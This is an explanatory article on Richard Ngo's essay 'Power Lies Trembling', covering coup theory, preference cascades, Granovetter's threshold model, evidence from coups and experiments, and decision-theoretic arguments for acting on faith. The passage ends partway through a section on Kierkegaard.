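# Richard Ngo's "Power Lies Trembling": coups, preference cascades and political power under AI

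## The essay, its three books and the threshold model

*Power Lies Trembling* (2025) is an essay by Richard Ngo about where political power comes from. Ngo argues that power rests on expectations. A ruler stays in charge as long as most people expect most others to keep obeying, and can fall very quickly once they stop expecting it. The essay is written as a review of three books, on military coups, public opinion and religious faith. It appeared on 22 February 2025 on Ngo's blog, Mind the Future, and on LessWrong, a forum mostly about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Ngo worked at DeepMind and then, from 2021 to 2024, at OpenAI, researching AI governance and alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He now works independently.

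The essay's title takes a word from each of its three books. *Seizing Power: The Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (2014) is by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who spent a year in Ghana interviewing people from both sides of that country's many coups. The book seems to have begun as his dissertation, according to Anderson's *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (2016). *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), by the economist Timur Kuran, is about preference falsification, his term for yielding to social pressure by publicly expressing a view one does not privately hold. *Fear and Trembling* (1843), by the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, is a meditation on the biblical Abraham, who prepares to kill his son at God's command while believing that things will turn out well.

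Ngo joins the three books into one argument. Singh holds that military officers in a coup want above all to end up on the winning side, so each officer's choice depends on what he expects the others to choose, and the ruler's popularity and firepower matter less than one would think. Kuran finds a similar pattern in public opinion. People adjust the political opinions they express to fit what they take everyone else to believe, so an arrangement that most people dislike can last for decades and then collapse in a preference cascade, a rapid shift in which each person who changes sides makes it easier for the next. The essay then turns to how someone inside such a system should act. She can't predict other people as a detached observer would, because they are also trying to predict her. She needs a stance as well as an analysis, and Ngo looks for one in Kierkegaard's knight of faith, who can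 see no rescue coming and believes in it anyway. Evidence can support or undermine Singh's and Kuran's claims about how societies behave, but a reader could accept both and still reject the advice Ngo draws from Kierkegaard.

Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, writes almost nothing about AI in the essay. He mentions AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) only once, when he lists it with capitalism and the ideology of progress as examples of hyperstition. Hyperstition is the writer Nick Land's term for an idea that comes true because people believe in it. Ngo draws no conclusion about AI and political power.

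### Coordination games, common knowledge and Schelling points

Most of the essay's vocabulary comes from game theory, and an example from the economist Thomas Schelling can illustrate nearly all of it. The *Common Knowledge* entry (2001) of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through the example, in which a couple lose each other in a department store. Neither minds where they meet, as long as they both go to the same place. This makes it a coordination game, a situation in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to choose. If the store has four floors, there are four equally good outcomes. Thinking harder does not obviously help, because he should try the second floor only if he expects her to, she will go there only if she expects him to, and so on without end.

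Couples do find each other, though, usually because some place stands out. If both love cappuccino and each knows that the other does, both will head for the coffee bar. The coffee bar is then a Schelling point, an option people converge on without communicating because each expects the others to pick it. Schelling called this a focal point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), according to the American Economic Association.

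It is not enough for both of them to know about the coffee bar. Suppose it opened last week, and each noticed it separately without mentioning it. Neither knows that the other knows, so neither has a reason to wait there. Then a loudspeaker announcement advertises the new coffee bar. Neither learns anything new about the store, but each now knows that the other has heard the announcement, and knows that the other knows this too. The coffee bar has become common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on.

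According to Ngo's account of Singh, coup plotters who capture a radio station mostly use it to announce that they have already won, and spend little airtime arguing for their cause. Even if an officer doesn't believe the broadcast, he should fall in line if he thinks his colleagues will believe it. If they only think that he will believe it, they will still fall in line, and so should he. Singh uses the phrase "making a fact" for creating the shared belief that one side has won, which then makes it true.

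The couple in the department store have the same interests, however, whereas officers in a coup have a preferred side and can be shot for guessing wrong. A coup resembles the department store case only to the extent that officers care more about being on the winning side than about which side wins. Game theory can't settle whether they do, because that depends on the officers' actual motives.

### The threshold model

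Ngo most values Kuran's book for its formal model of how opinion tips. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the classic statement of that model, adapting the idea from Schelling's work on segregated neighbourhoods. His *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) is mostly about riots. A person's threshold is the share of the group he would have to see rioting before he joined in. The costs of joining fall as the riot grows, because arrest becomes less likely, and at the threshold the benefits begin to exceed the costs for him. Someone with a threshold of zero will riot alone, while someone with a threshold of 100% will never riot.

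Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and who are therefore willing to act when a share x is acting. If a share x is acting now, F(x) will act at the next step and F(F(x)) at the step after that. Granovetter writes this as r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share rioting at time t. Participation stops changing when F(x) = x, because the people willing to act are then exactly the people already acting. On a graph of F against x, these equilibria are the points where the curve meets the 45-degree diagonal. Participation grows where the curve lies above the diagonal, because more people are willing to act than are acting, and shrinks where the curve lies below it.

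Whether an equilibrium survives a small disturbance depends on how steep the curve is at that point. If participation drifts slightly from an equilibrium, the gap one step later is roughly the original gap multiplied by the slope. With a slope of one half, a gap of four percentage points shrinks to two, then one, as participation returns to the equilibrium. With a slope of two, the same gap grows to eight points, then sixteen. So an equilibrium is stable where the curve crosses the diagonal with a slope below one, and unstable where the slope is above one. The slope measures how many more people each newcomer brings along.

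Granovetter's best-known example has 100 people in a square, each with a different threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the window would still break, but nobody would be willing to be the second rioter, and the riot would end with one participant. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among respectable onlookers in the second.

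When k people are rioting, exactly k + 1 are willing to, so the curve runs one person above the diagonal all the way up. The crowd is so delicate because the riot stalls wherever that margin disappears.

A crowd this orderly is unlikely to exist, so Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve around an average of 25. If the thresholds are tightly bunched, there are too few instigators, and the riot stops at about six people or fewer. As the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, the final number of rioters jumps from about six to nearly 100. At that value, the low, stable crossing merges with the unstable one above it. Beyond it, both disappear, leaving only the crossing near the top.

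Ngo explains the model with facemasks, using graphs from Eric Neyman's blog post *Social behavior curves, equilibria, and radicalism* (2021), which calls the graph of F a social behavior curve. On Neyman's invented curve for masks, the median person will wear one if at least 35% of other people do. So if 35% wear masks and people come to know it, about 50% will be willing to, and the number rises until it reaches a stable equilibrium at about 65%. There are also stable equilibria at zero and about 96%, and unstable ones at about 25% and 90%. Mask-wearing therefore falls to zero if it starts at 24%, but rises to about 65% if it starts at 26%.

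Ngo draws an S-shaped curve for coups. The pressure to be on the winning side is so strong that hardly anyone will stay in a minority, which leaves two stable outcomes, with everyone backing either the government or the plotters. An unstable equilibrium lies between them, where the curve is steep. Once people work out which side of that equilibrium they are on, support shifts rapidly toward the stable outcome on that side. Ngo sketches the curve without estimating it from any actual coup.

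In the model, persuasion shifts the whole curve. In Neyman's illustration, an argument lowers everyone's threshold by five points, so people who needed to see 80% of others on board now need only 75%, and the curve slides five points to the left. Usually this has little effect, and perhaps 3% more people take up the behaviour. But sometimes the curve dips only just below the diagonal beyond the current equilibrium, and the same shift lifts that stretch above the diagonal. The old equilibrium then disappears, and participation climbs to a new one at around 85%, by which point about half the population has changed its behaviour. Sliding the curve back does not undo this, because the high equilibrium moves down only a little and people stay close to it. This is Neyman's explanation of why rapid social changes so rarely reverse.

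Ngo thinks this vindicates, in theory, people who defy a consensus, but he adds that someone who argues for a cause in public often has more effect as one more visible supporter than through the argument itself. An extra supporter moves the crowd slightly along the curve without changing the curve. This can tip the outcome only if the numbers are already at an unstable equilibrium, which is hard to tell. Neyman thinks estimating the curve's shape is a huge challenge and doubts that surveys would help much, because people do not know their own thresholds. The model is therefore much more useful for explaining a sudden change afterwards than for predicting when one will happen.

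### Where the model falls short

Ngo lists four limits of the threshold model. First, it gives people only two options, but most people on most issues would rather not commit themselves, especially in a coup. With a third option, support can cycle without settling. Second, the model treats support as all or nothing, though real support ranges from lukewarm to fervent. Third, it does not account for how support has changed over time, so it cannot represent the momentum of a movement that has been growing for months. Fourth, it treats everyone symmetrically, as if each person responded to the whole crowd, when people respond mostly to those around them.

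That last simplification can reverse the result. Granovetter imagined a man with a threshold of 50% in a crowd of 100 where 48 are rioting, so he should stay out. But suppose he knows 20 of the people there, 15 of them have joined, and a friend's example weighs twice as much with him as a stranger's. He then sees the equivalent of 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. Granovetter's colleagues ran simulations with such friendships. The crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, in which everyone riots when everyone watches everyone, most often ended up with one rioter.

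Another simplification, which Ngo does not list, is that everyone follows their threshold exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) relaxed this assumption in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. They simulated crowds with thresholds drawn from Granovetter's bell curve at its most sensitive point, and let people occasionally join too early, hold back or drop out, with an average error rate of about 3%. Under the strict rule, a quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. With the errors, nearly all of them reached it within 25 steps, because eventually someone joined early and closed the gap that had stopped the others. Groups of ten stayed almost as erratic as before. If this carries over to real politics, the extreme sensitivity in Granovetter's square is partly an artefact of the strict rule, and one person's nerve should matter less in a crowd of thousands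 than among ten generals.

The model also fits coups awkwardly. Granovetter offered it as an improvement on game theory, which typically has everyone choose at the same moment. In his model, people act in turn, and each can see how many have already acted. Officers in the first hours of a coup mostly cannot see this and have to guess, which is why a radio station is worth capturing. To apply the model to them, x has to mean the share of people they expect to act. A single broadcast can then move x a long way at once, before anyone has changed sides, so the model's step-by-step climb no longer describes what happens.

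### Reception

The essay drew 29 comments on LessWrong, and the editors promoted it to the site's curated selection. The editor who announced the promotion liked the graphs and the teaching but said the basic model felt like one already explained in several other places. Another reader found the ideas mostly familiar from earlier posts on game theory.

According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling and Granovetter both published general versions of the threshold model at about the same time in the 1970s. Macy and Evtushenko report that Granovetter's article had more than 5,000 citations by 2020. Neyman seems to have arrived at his curves independently, and added a note to his post after someone pointed out that sociologists already used them. Ngo's essay is new in using the model to connect Singh's work on coups to Kierkegaard's on faith.

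A reader brought AI into the discussion in a long comment, arguing that society's response to the risk of an AI catastrophe is itself stuck in a bad equilibrium. According to the comment, many people call the risk substantial, but almost nobody calls for sacrifices on the scale it would justify, because each person sees everyone else doing nothing and assumes they must have good reasons.

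## Evidence from coups and from studies of public opinion

Singh's book largely tests whether officers in a coup prioritize being on the winning side. He contrasts his theory with two older ones, one that compares coups to elections and another that compares them to battles.

### Three accounts of why coups succeed

The view that a coup is like an election, won by the side with more support, implies that hated rulers should soon fall, but many do not. On this view, soldiers and civilians back the plotters when they are unhappy enough with the ruler, which would explain how the Arab Spring uprisings toppled governments with very little force of their own. Plotters who capture a radio station should use it to argue their case, and they should have little use for an empty palace. Opinion polls can also mislead. The reviewer of Singh's book in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read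 this first* had once judged another coup in Lesotho unlikely because the great majority of citizens told pollsters that they rejected military rule. After a reply from Singh, the reviewer conceded that such polls do not predict whether people will support a coup when it comes.

The battle account puts tactics first. In *Coup d'État*, a handbook first published in 1968, Luttwak (2016) tells plotters to arrest the ministers who control the army and police, block the roads into the capital, close the airport and cut the government's communications. These steps keep loyal troops away for the short time the plotters need to take power. In July 1918, rebels against the Bolsheviks seized Moscow's telegraph office and cabled the country for support, but they forgot the telephone exchange, which Lenin used to call for troops.

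On this view, plotters take a broadcasting station to gain sole control of what people hear, and they occupy the government district to control movement. Unpopular rulers survive by splitting their forces into rival armies, guards and spy services, so that nobody else has a monopoly of force. South Korea gave up this precaution in 1977 when it merged three military security agencies. Two years later, the general in charge of the merged agency used it to take power. The battle account also has some statistical support. Using data on coups from 1950 to 2017, *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews 2025) found that plotters who captured the leader were more likely to succeed.

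In Singh's account, officers join whichever side they expect to win, so plotters should use the radio to make the coup's success look certain rather than to argue their case. They should seize palaces and parliaments because everyone can see who holds them. A hated ruler can last for decades as long as each officer expects the others to obey. Luttwak's view is closer to Singh's than the label "battle" suggests. He wants tanks in the main squares partly because they are visible evidence of power, and he thinks coups rarely succeed if the plotters use their guns much.

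Singh models a coup with a game called the battle of the sexes, according to *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz's review in The Strategy Bridge. In this game, a couple want to spend the evening together but, unlike the couple lost in the department store, they prefer different places.

A made-up example shows how much an officer's preferences matter. Suppose he prefers the government, and gains 2 if he backs it and it wins, 1 if he backs a coup that succeeds, and 0 if he backs the loser. He should join the coup only if he thinks it has more than a two-thirds chance of success. If the winners shoot the losers, so that backing the loser gives him −10 instead of 0, he should join once he thinks the chance is above about 52%. As losing becomes more dangerous, his decision depends less on his own preference and more on what he expects the other officers to do.

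### Singh's interviews and data

Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on 300 hours of interviews and a dataset of 471 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000. Singh looked closely at seven attempts in Ghana from 1967 to 1981. Orbach (2017) writes in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that most of the officers told Singh their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They chose the likely winner to protect themselves and their soldiers.

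This is direct evidence about motives, but it relies on the officers' own accounts, and wanting to avoid bloodshed is a respectable reason to give years later for having backed a junta. Singh had a similar problem when he asked why people launch coups. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), he recalled that some plotters blamed an elected leader for becoming less democratic, and that he found this convincing until he learned they had started plotting years earlier. Even after interviewing someone for about six hours and talking to people who knew him, Singh could not settle the question.

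Singh's dataset of 471 coup attempts, 238 of which succeeded, doesn't depend on anyone's memory of their motives. He sorts the attempts by the rank of the plotters, with generals at the top, majors and colonels in the middle, and captains, other junior officers and enlisted men at the bottom. He finds that higher-ranking plotters succeed more often, and thinks this is because generals can more easily make the outcome look settled. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) reports a similar gap in its own data on 477 attempts from 1950 to 2017. Officers who belonged to the political elite succeeded 76.4% of the time, and officers outside it 29%. This isn't purely a difference in rank, since a colonel on a ruling junta counts as elite and a general without political power does not.

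Sutton (2016) objects in *Seizing Power*, a review of the book, that higher rank may simply bring more firepower. Singh has a partial answer, because the majors and colonels in his middle group directly command the fighting units. If firepower alone decided coups, they should succeed at least as often as generals, whose orders have no effect unless the colonels obey. But generals may also be able to get close to the ruler and arrest him more easily, which would fit the battle account.

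Coup success rates are also hard to interpret. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, points out that plotters choose to act once their prospects justify the risk. The success rate therefore reflects how much risk they will accept. Junior officers may fail more often partly because they accept worse odds.

Singh's other statistical evidence is that coups tend to succeed where earlier coups did. He takes this as a sign that officers judge a coup's chances by what happened last time. Rabinowitz is unconvinced, since officers could just as easily blame earlier failures on incompetent plotters.

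### Ghana and the Soviet Union

By 1978, almost all of Ghana's senior commanders wanted to remove the country's military ruler, Ignatius Acheampong. They couldn't confirm this with one another, because a meeting of all of them without him would have looked like a plot. Then Acheampong sent one general a letter criticising the command structure. The general used it as a pretext to call a series of meetings, which ended in a bloodless coup in Acheampong's own office. The elections account can explain why he fell, since nearly everyone who mattered was against him, but not why he lasted until they had an excuse to meet.

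Jerry Rawlings, a flight lieutenant in Ghana's air force, took power with fewer than a dozen armed men. Ngo, who retells the story from Singh, gives no date, but the details fit Rawlings's second coup, on 31 December 1981. The government broadcast warnings about Rawlings and pleaded with people not to cooperate with him, but soldiers mainly learned from this that the government was frightened. Soldiers who met the rebels had heard all sorts of rumours and didn't know how many others had joined them. The easiest thing was to stand aside, and each soldier who did made Rawlings look stronger. However, he had led the junta that seized power in June 1979, so soldiers already had reason to think he could win, whereas an obscure junior officer with a dozen men would probably have failed.

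The plotters in Moscow in August 1991 had nearly every advantage that Rawlings lacked. They included almost all the senior members of the Soviet government, and they acted while the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was on holiday. But they let Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, reach the Russian parliament. Yeltsin made speeches there asserting his moral legitimacy, while his allies spread rumours that many soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters had the building surrounded, but they quarrelled, delayed and came to doubt that their troops would obey them. They called off the assault at the last moment, and the coup collapsed soon after.

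This is Singh's strongest example, because the losers had both higher rank and more firepower. But Ngo concedes that Yeltsin could not have won the contest over expectations if the plotters had captured him at the start. Ngo thinks the three accounts probably describe complementary dynamics, and notes that Singh makes few predictions in advance.

Rabinowitz finds a case in Singh's own book that fits his theory badly. In Ghana in 1967, plotters controlled the message well enough to discourage senior officers from resisting. The coup failed when mid-ranking officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters. Singh counts this as a near miss that shows the power of messaging, but loyalty seems to have mattered more.

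Orbach, a historian, complains that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from one country, and that Singh's data leave out every coup before 1950. He offers two earlier coup attempts from his own research. In July 1944, many German officers at first believed the plotters' assurances that the whole army had joined the coup against Hitler. Even sympathisers began to desert once Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, announced on the radio that Hitler was alive. In February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo. Some undecided commanders considered joining them until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down.

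Orbach concludes that ideology matters in coups, whereas Singh says it does not. Orbach is right about these two cases, but in both, ideology seems to have worked largely through expectations about what others would do. A German general who did not revere Hitler could still expect that his troops would not turn against Hitler.

### Radio and television since 2024

Ngo himself predicts that radio will still be important for coups in developing countries, even though most people now get their news elsewhere. The internet carries far more information, but a country has only a few main radio channels, so anyone listening can assume that everyone else has heard the same thing. Luttwak writes in his 2016 preface that plotters can't expect to gain much from "the radio station" in an age of social media, but in the body of the book he still calls control of the central mass media "our most important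 weapon" after a coup.

The failed 2016 coup in Turkey suggests that seizing broadcasters may not be enough for a coup to succeed. The plotters took over the state broadcaster and CNN Turk, but President Erdogan addressed the nation through an aide's iPhone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks.

Madagascar had a successful coup in October 2025. After weeks of youth-led protests, an elite army unit called CAPSAT joined the protesters on a Saturday. According to JURIST's *Madagascar president flees country amid ‘coup’ warning* (2025), the unit announced that day that all orders to the army, navy and air force would come from its headquarters, and on Sunday it appointed a new army chief. On Monday, soldiers tried to take over the state broadcaster, which delayed a speech by President Andry Rajoelina for hours. The speech eventually went out on Facebook (Michigan Public, 2025). On Tuesday,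 parliament voted to impeach him, and a CAPSAT colonel said on national radio, "We have taken the power" (DW, 2025).

*Madagascar military says it has taken control of government* (Imray, 2025) reported that the colonel made his announcement in front of a ceremonial presidential palace, so the coup had both the broadcast and the symbolic building that Singh would expect. But Rajoelina had already fled. CAPSAT made its boldest attempt to "make a fact" three days before the announcement, when this single unit claimed to command the entire military.

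A coup attempt in Benin failed on 7 December 2025. International IDEA's *Benin* (2025) reports that soldiers attacked the homes of President Patrice Talon and senior officers, then announced on state television that they had removed him. They had not captured him, and loyal troops regained control the same day with Nigerian air support and French intelligence. A mutiny in Niger also failed in August 2026. Ehigiator's *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (2026) reports that state television went off the air for just over an hour and returned with a statement from the defence minister. AP (2026) reported that Russian forces gave the government air and ground support.

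Soldiers and governments still care who controls the main broadcaster, as Ngo expected, though in Benin and Niger it was a television station. There is much less evidence that controlling it decides the outcome. Singh's theory also explains little about the role of foreign forces, which mattered in both failed coups. An announcement that the president has fallen is unlikely to win over a Nigerian pilot flying over Benin, because he is not trying to work out which side the local officers will join.

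### Preference falsification and segregation

Kuran's theory deals with people who risk disapproval or losing their jobs, but usually not death. When they decide what to say in public, they weigh the satisfaction of being honest against the penalty they expect from other people, which depends on what everyone else is saying.

Kuran's best-known American example is racial segregation. He argues that white opinion turned against segregation well before it ended, but that white people did not know how many others had changed their minds. Ngo quotes figures from Kuran's book and attributes them to a 1970s study. According to these figures, 18% of white Americans favoured segregation, while 47% believed that most white Americans did.

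The study appears to be Hubert O'Gorman's *Pluralistic Ignorance and White Estimates of White Support for Racial Segregation* (1975), which used survey data from 1968, four years after the Civil Rights Act outlawed segregation in public places. The data show that many white people overestimated support for segregation after the law had changed. Kuran's argument depends on the claim that the same mistake had kept segregation going in the 1950s, which data from 1968 can't show.

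They also measure pluralistic ignorance, which is slightly different from preference falsification. Pluralistic ignorance is psychologists' term for people misjudging what others think, and it can happen without anyone hiding a view, for instance if people rarely discuss the subject. Kuran's own theory is another reason for caution, because by 1968 some white people may have been embarrassed to tell an interviewer that they favoured segregation. If so, the true share was higher than 18% and the misjudgement was smaller than it looks.

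### Experiments on tipping and protest

Experiments can change what people see others doing and then measure how they respond. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker, Brackbill and colleagues (2018) put 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, group members were randomly paired, and the two partners tried to give the same name to a face in a photograph. They earned money if their answers matched and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, a few confederates of the researchers began to insist on a different one.

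Groups kept the old name when confederates made up less than about 25% of members, and switched to the new one at about 25% or more. In one case, a single extra confederate changed the outcome. This is good evidence that a stubborn minority can change a convention. But the participants had no stake in which name won and were paid to agree with one another, so the researchers had built a coordination game into the experiment. The confederates also risked nothing by holding out. The researchers expected the critical share to vary between settings, so the 25% figure can't be treated as a general rule for politics.

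Cantoni, Yang, Yuchtman and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, studied a real protest and found the opposite of a cascade. They asked more than 1,200 university students in Hong Kong whether they planned to join the pro-democracy march on 1 July 2016, and paid them for accurate guesses about how many others would go. The day before the march, they told a random subset what their fellow students were planning, and afterwards they asked everyone whether they had gone. Students who learned that more people were planning to march than they had thought became less likely to go, while those who learned that fewer were planning to march became more likely to go.

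The threshold model assumes that people become more willing to act as more others act. If the Hong Kong students are typical of a movement, people instead become less willing, probably because marching takes up a day and someone who wants the march to succeed can stay at home if enough others are going. The curve then slopes downward and can cross the diagonal only once, so there is a single equilibrium and no tipping point.

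This result doesn't refute the model for coups. An officer who stays loyal while everyone else defects may be shot, whereas a student who misses a well-attended march loses very little. The July march was also an annual, usually peaceful event, so a bigger crowd did not make it much safer to attend. Numbers should matter more in an illegal protest, where the police can't arrest everyone. But the result does mean that widespread private agreement isn't enough to show that a cascade is possible. That also requires evidence that people in that situation want to do what the others are doing.

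Kuran doubts that anyone can reliably predict preference cascades. His article *Now Out of Never* (1991), on the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe, cites a survey of East Germans taken about four months after communism fell there. Asked whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution, 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise. Kuran's explanation is that people who hide their opinions from the government also hide them from one another and from anyone trying to forecast a revolt. Evidence gathered after a regime falls is also unreliable, because its former supporters have good reason to say they opposed it all along.

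## The argument for acting on faith, and its objections

Kuran writes about observers who fail to forecast a revolt. Ngo thinks that someone deciding whether to join one has a further problem. She can't estimate the social behavior curve, work out how many people will turn up, and then decide, because her choice and everyone else's depend on each other ("You are the curve," Ngo tells the reader). The others are making the same estimate, and what they expect depends partly on what people like her will do. She also keeps revealing how she makes decisions.

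### One protester's decision

Suppose people across a city are each deciding at home, at the same moment, whether to march against the ruler. Under causal decision theory, the rule of choosing the act with the best effects, each should treat everyone else's turnout as fixed, because a private decision can't affect it. Ngo thinks this is misleading and wants each protester to reason that if she marches, others are more likely to march too, even though they can't find out what she chose.

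Two rival rules allow this. The first, evidential decision theory, is to choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. The second is functional decision theory. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that people treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best result. If two people reason in the same way, they run the same function, so whoever settles its output settles it for both.

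Newcomb's problem is the usual illustration. A player can take a closed box alone, or take both it and a second box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that she would take that box alone. Her choice can't change what is in the box, so under causal decision theory she should take both, and she will then almost certainly find the closed one empty. Under the other two rules she should take only the closed box, and will probably get the million.

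In the city, suppose a successful protest is worth 100 to her whether or not she joins, and she loses 50 if she joins one that fails. If the chance of success is 50% whatever she does, joining is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 25, and staying at home is worth 50. Staying at home is better at any fixed chance of success below 100%, because she benefits from a success either way and avoids the loss if the protest fails. The Hong Kong students who stayed away when they expected a big march may have reasoned like this.

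Suppose success is 70% likely if she joins and 30% likely if she stays at home. Joining is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50 = 55, and staying at home is worth 30. If the chances are 60% and 40% instead, both options are worth 40. More generally, if the chance of success is p given that she joins and q given that she stays at home, she should join when 100(p − q) is greater than 50(1 − p). If p is a third or lower, no correlation is strong enough to justify joining.

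The argument therefore works only if one person's choice is a strong sign of what a whole city will do. Failure is worse in Ngo's own scene than in this example, because the regime arrests or kills the protesters if too few turn up. If her loss from failure is 1,000 instead of 50, the break-even point is about 92% against 8%.

### The link between strangers' decisions

One person's decision is some evidence about other people's, as a single answer in an opinion poll would be. Suppose someone is deciding whether to join a protest that will succeed if more than half of the people like her join, and every share from none to all seems equally likely to her. If she is a typical member of the group, success is 75% likely given that she joins and 25% likely given that she doesn't, a difference easily large enough for Ngo's argument.

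But the argument fails if she knows even a little about what other people will do. If she knows what 14 similar people will do, and they are evenly split, the figures become 59.8% and 40.2%, just short of what she needs. With 100 such people, the figures are about 54% and 46%. So the argument works best where people know almost nothing about one another's intentions. Kuran thinks repressive governments produce roughly that condition.

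Knowing her own motives weakens the link as well. If she and her neighbours are angry about the same thing, her anger is evidence that they may march. Once she has noticed the anger, though, actually marching adds little to that evidence. This is a bigger problem under functional decision theory, which requires people to share reasoning and not just a mood. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that functional decision theory does better than evidential decision theory in the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, and smoking itself is harmless. Giving up smoking would be evidence that a person doesn't have the lesion, but it wouldn't reduce their risk of cancer. Similarly, if people march together because of a common cause such as anger, her decision to march might be evidence that others will march without affecting whether they do.

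Voters face the same question at lower stakes, since one ballot rarely decides an election. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) found that people choose acts that are signs of a good outcome even when the acts don't cause it. They suggested that people vote partly because they treat their own turnout as if it made like-minded people vote too, and called this the voter's illusion. The political scientist Robert Grafstein, by contrast, uses Newcomb's problem to explain why people vote, according to the University of Georgia's *Philosophical Thought Experiment Sheds Light on Why Some Choose to Vote*. Quattrone and Tversky's experiments suggest that some people reason as Ngo recommends, but they don't measure how closely strangers' decisions are correlated.

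Even supporters of this kind of reasoning attach conditions to it. According to *rationality of voting in elections*, an explainer on the family of theories that includes functional decision theory, voting can be rational for large numbers of people, but may be irrational for someone who expects few others to decide for similar reasons. Voting usually takes only an hour or so, so even a weak link between one person's decision and other people's may be enough to justify it. But someone who joins a revolt could be killed, and the outcome may depend on soldiers and police, who probably reason least like her.

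### The pragmatist and the two knights

Ngo's more practical objection to calculating is that other people can tell. One of the three types of people he describes, the pragmatist, works out whether an unreasonably strong belief would be worthwhile, and adopts it if so. This takes political skill, because the pragmatist has to spot opportunities and judge what others expect. But his voice, his expression and the way his position shifts over time show people that he will leave when the odds get worse, so they don't rely on him.

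Parfit's hitchhiker, another problem that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, has the same structure. A driver who is good at reading faces finds a man stranded in the desert, and will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her there. Once he is safe, he gains nothing by paying. But if he is the sort of person who would then refuse, the driver can tell and leaves him behind. He is rescued only if he is someone who will keep his word even when doing so no longer benefits him.

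People can rely on the knight of resignation because he has already accepted the worst outcome. He suppresses hope and acts prepared to die. Ngo objects that someone who won't think about success will plan badly for it and inspire few others. The knight of faith looks at the worst case just as directly and sees no way that his faith could save him, but believes that he will be saved anyway. Ngo thinks this kind of person could found a movement, a country or a religion. His examples are George Washington stepping down after two terms as president, Winston Churchill holding out against Nazi Germany, Gandhi committing to non-violence, and Alexei Navalny returning to Russia.

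If someone will never change sides, everyone else has to plan around her. This part of the argument relies only on ordinary cause and effect, since other people see her resolve and respond to it. It could therefore be right even if strangers' private decisions are almost unrelated.

The claim that the resolve has to be sincere has less support. The confederates who changed the naming conventions in Centola's experiment were just following instructions, and the coup plotters Singh studied sometimes won by bluffing. Both cases are brief, however, and a bluff that works for one night may not last for the years a political movement takes.

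### Telling faith from delusion

Ngo says he has no simple recipe for deciding when to have faith. His partial answer is that faith coordinates people when it rests on values that many of them share, such as moral principles or a group identity, and when the motive is positive, like love or excitement. People then recognise something of themselves in the person who acts, and rally around that. Few will rally around someone's private fear. Fear for the whole group can attract followers, but Ngo expects it to create a neurotic and self-destructive movement.

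This test is hard to apply in advance. Preference falsification hides how many people share a value, so anyone thinking of acting has to guess. Motives are also hard to judge, and plenty of people have followed disastrous leaders out of love for their country. At best, the test identifies movements worth joining, and those movements can still fail. Navalny appealed to widely shared values and seems to have acted from hope, but the Russian authorities arrested him on his return in 2021, and he died in prison in 2024 with Vladimir Putin still in power.

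A reader on LessWrong suspected that the knight of faith was just a wishful thinker. In the reader's comparison, a rational person about to flip ten coins expects five heads, a wishful thinker expects ten because he badly needs them, and Ngo's knight seems to expect twenty. But a crowd's behavior, unlike a coin flip, depends partly on what people expect. Ngo treats "leap of faith" as nearly a synonym for hyperstition, or self-fulfilling belief.

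William James made a similar distinction in *The Will to Believe* (1896). He argued that faith is legitimate where it helps to create the fact, but recommended waiting for the evidence in physical science, where the facts don't depend on us. In his example, a few robbers can loot a train because they can count on one another, while each passenger fears being shot before anyone backs him up. If every passenger believed the others would fight back with him, they would all fight back, and nobody would try to rob trains.

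The reader still has a point, because the woman in the worked example can join while believing only that success is 70% likely if she does. She needs courage, but she doesn't need to be certain that she will be saved. Belief is also less powerful in some of the larger cases that Ngo counts as hyperstitions. For instance, it can bring money and researchers to AGI, but the machines still have to work. Ngo says that ideas on this scale are much harder to reason about than a coup.

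### Abraham and the tragic hero

Kierkegaard's test for faith in *Fear and Trembling* is nearly the reverse of Ngo's. He describes the true knight of faith as completely isolated, unable to help other knights and with no wish to guide anyone. The false knight is "sectarian" and joins a dozen comrades in the hope that together they can do what none of them could do alone.

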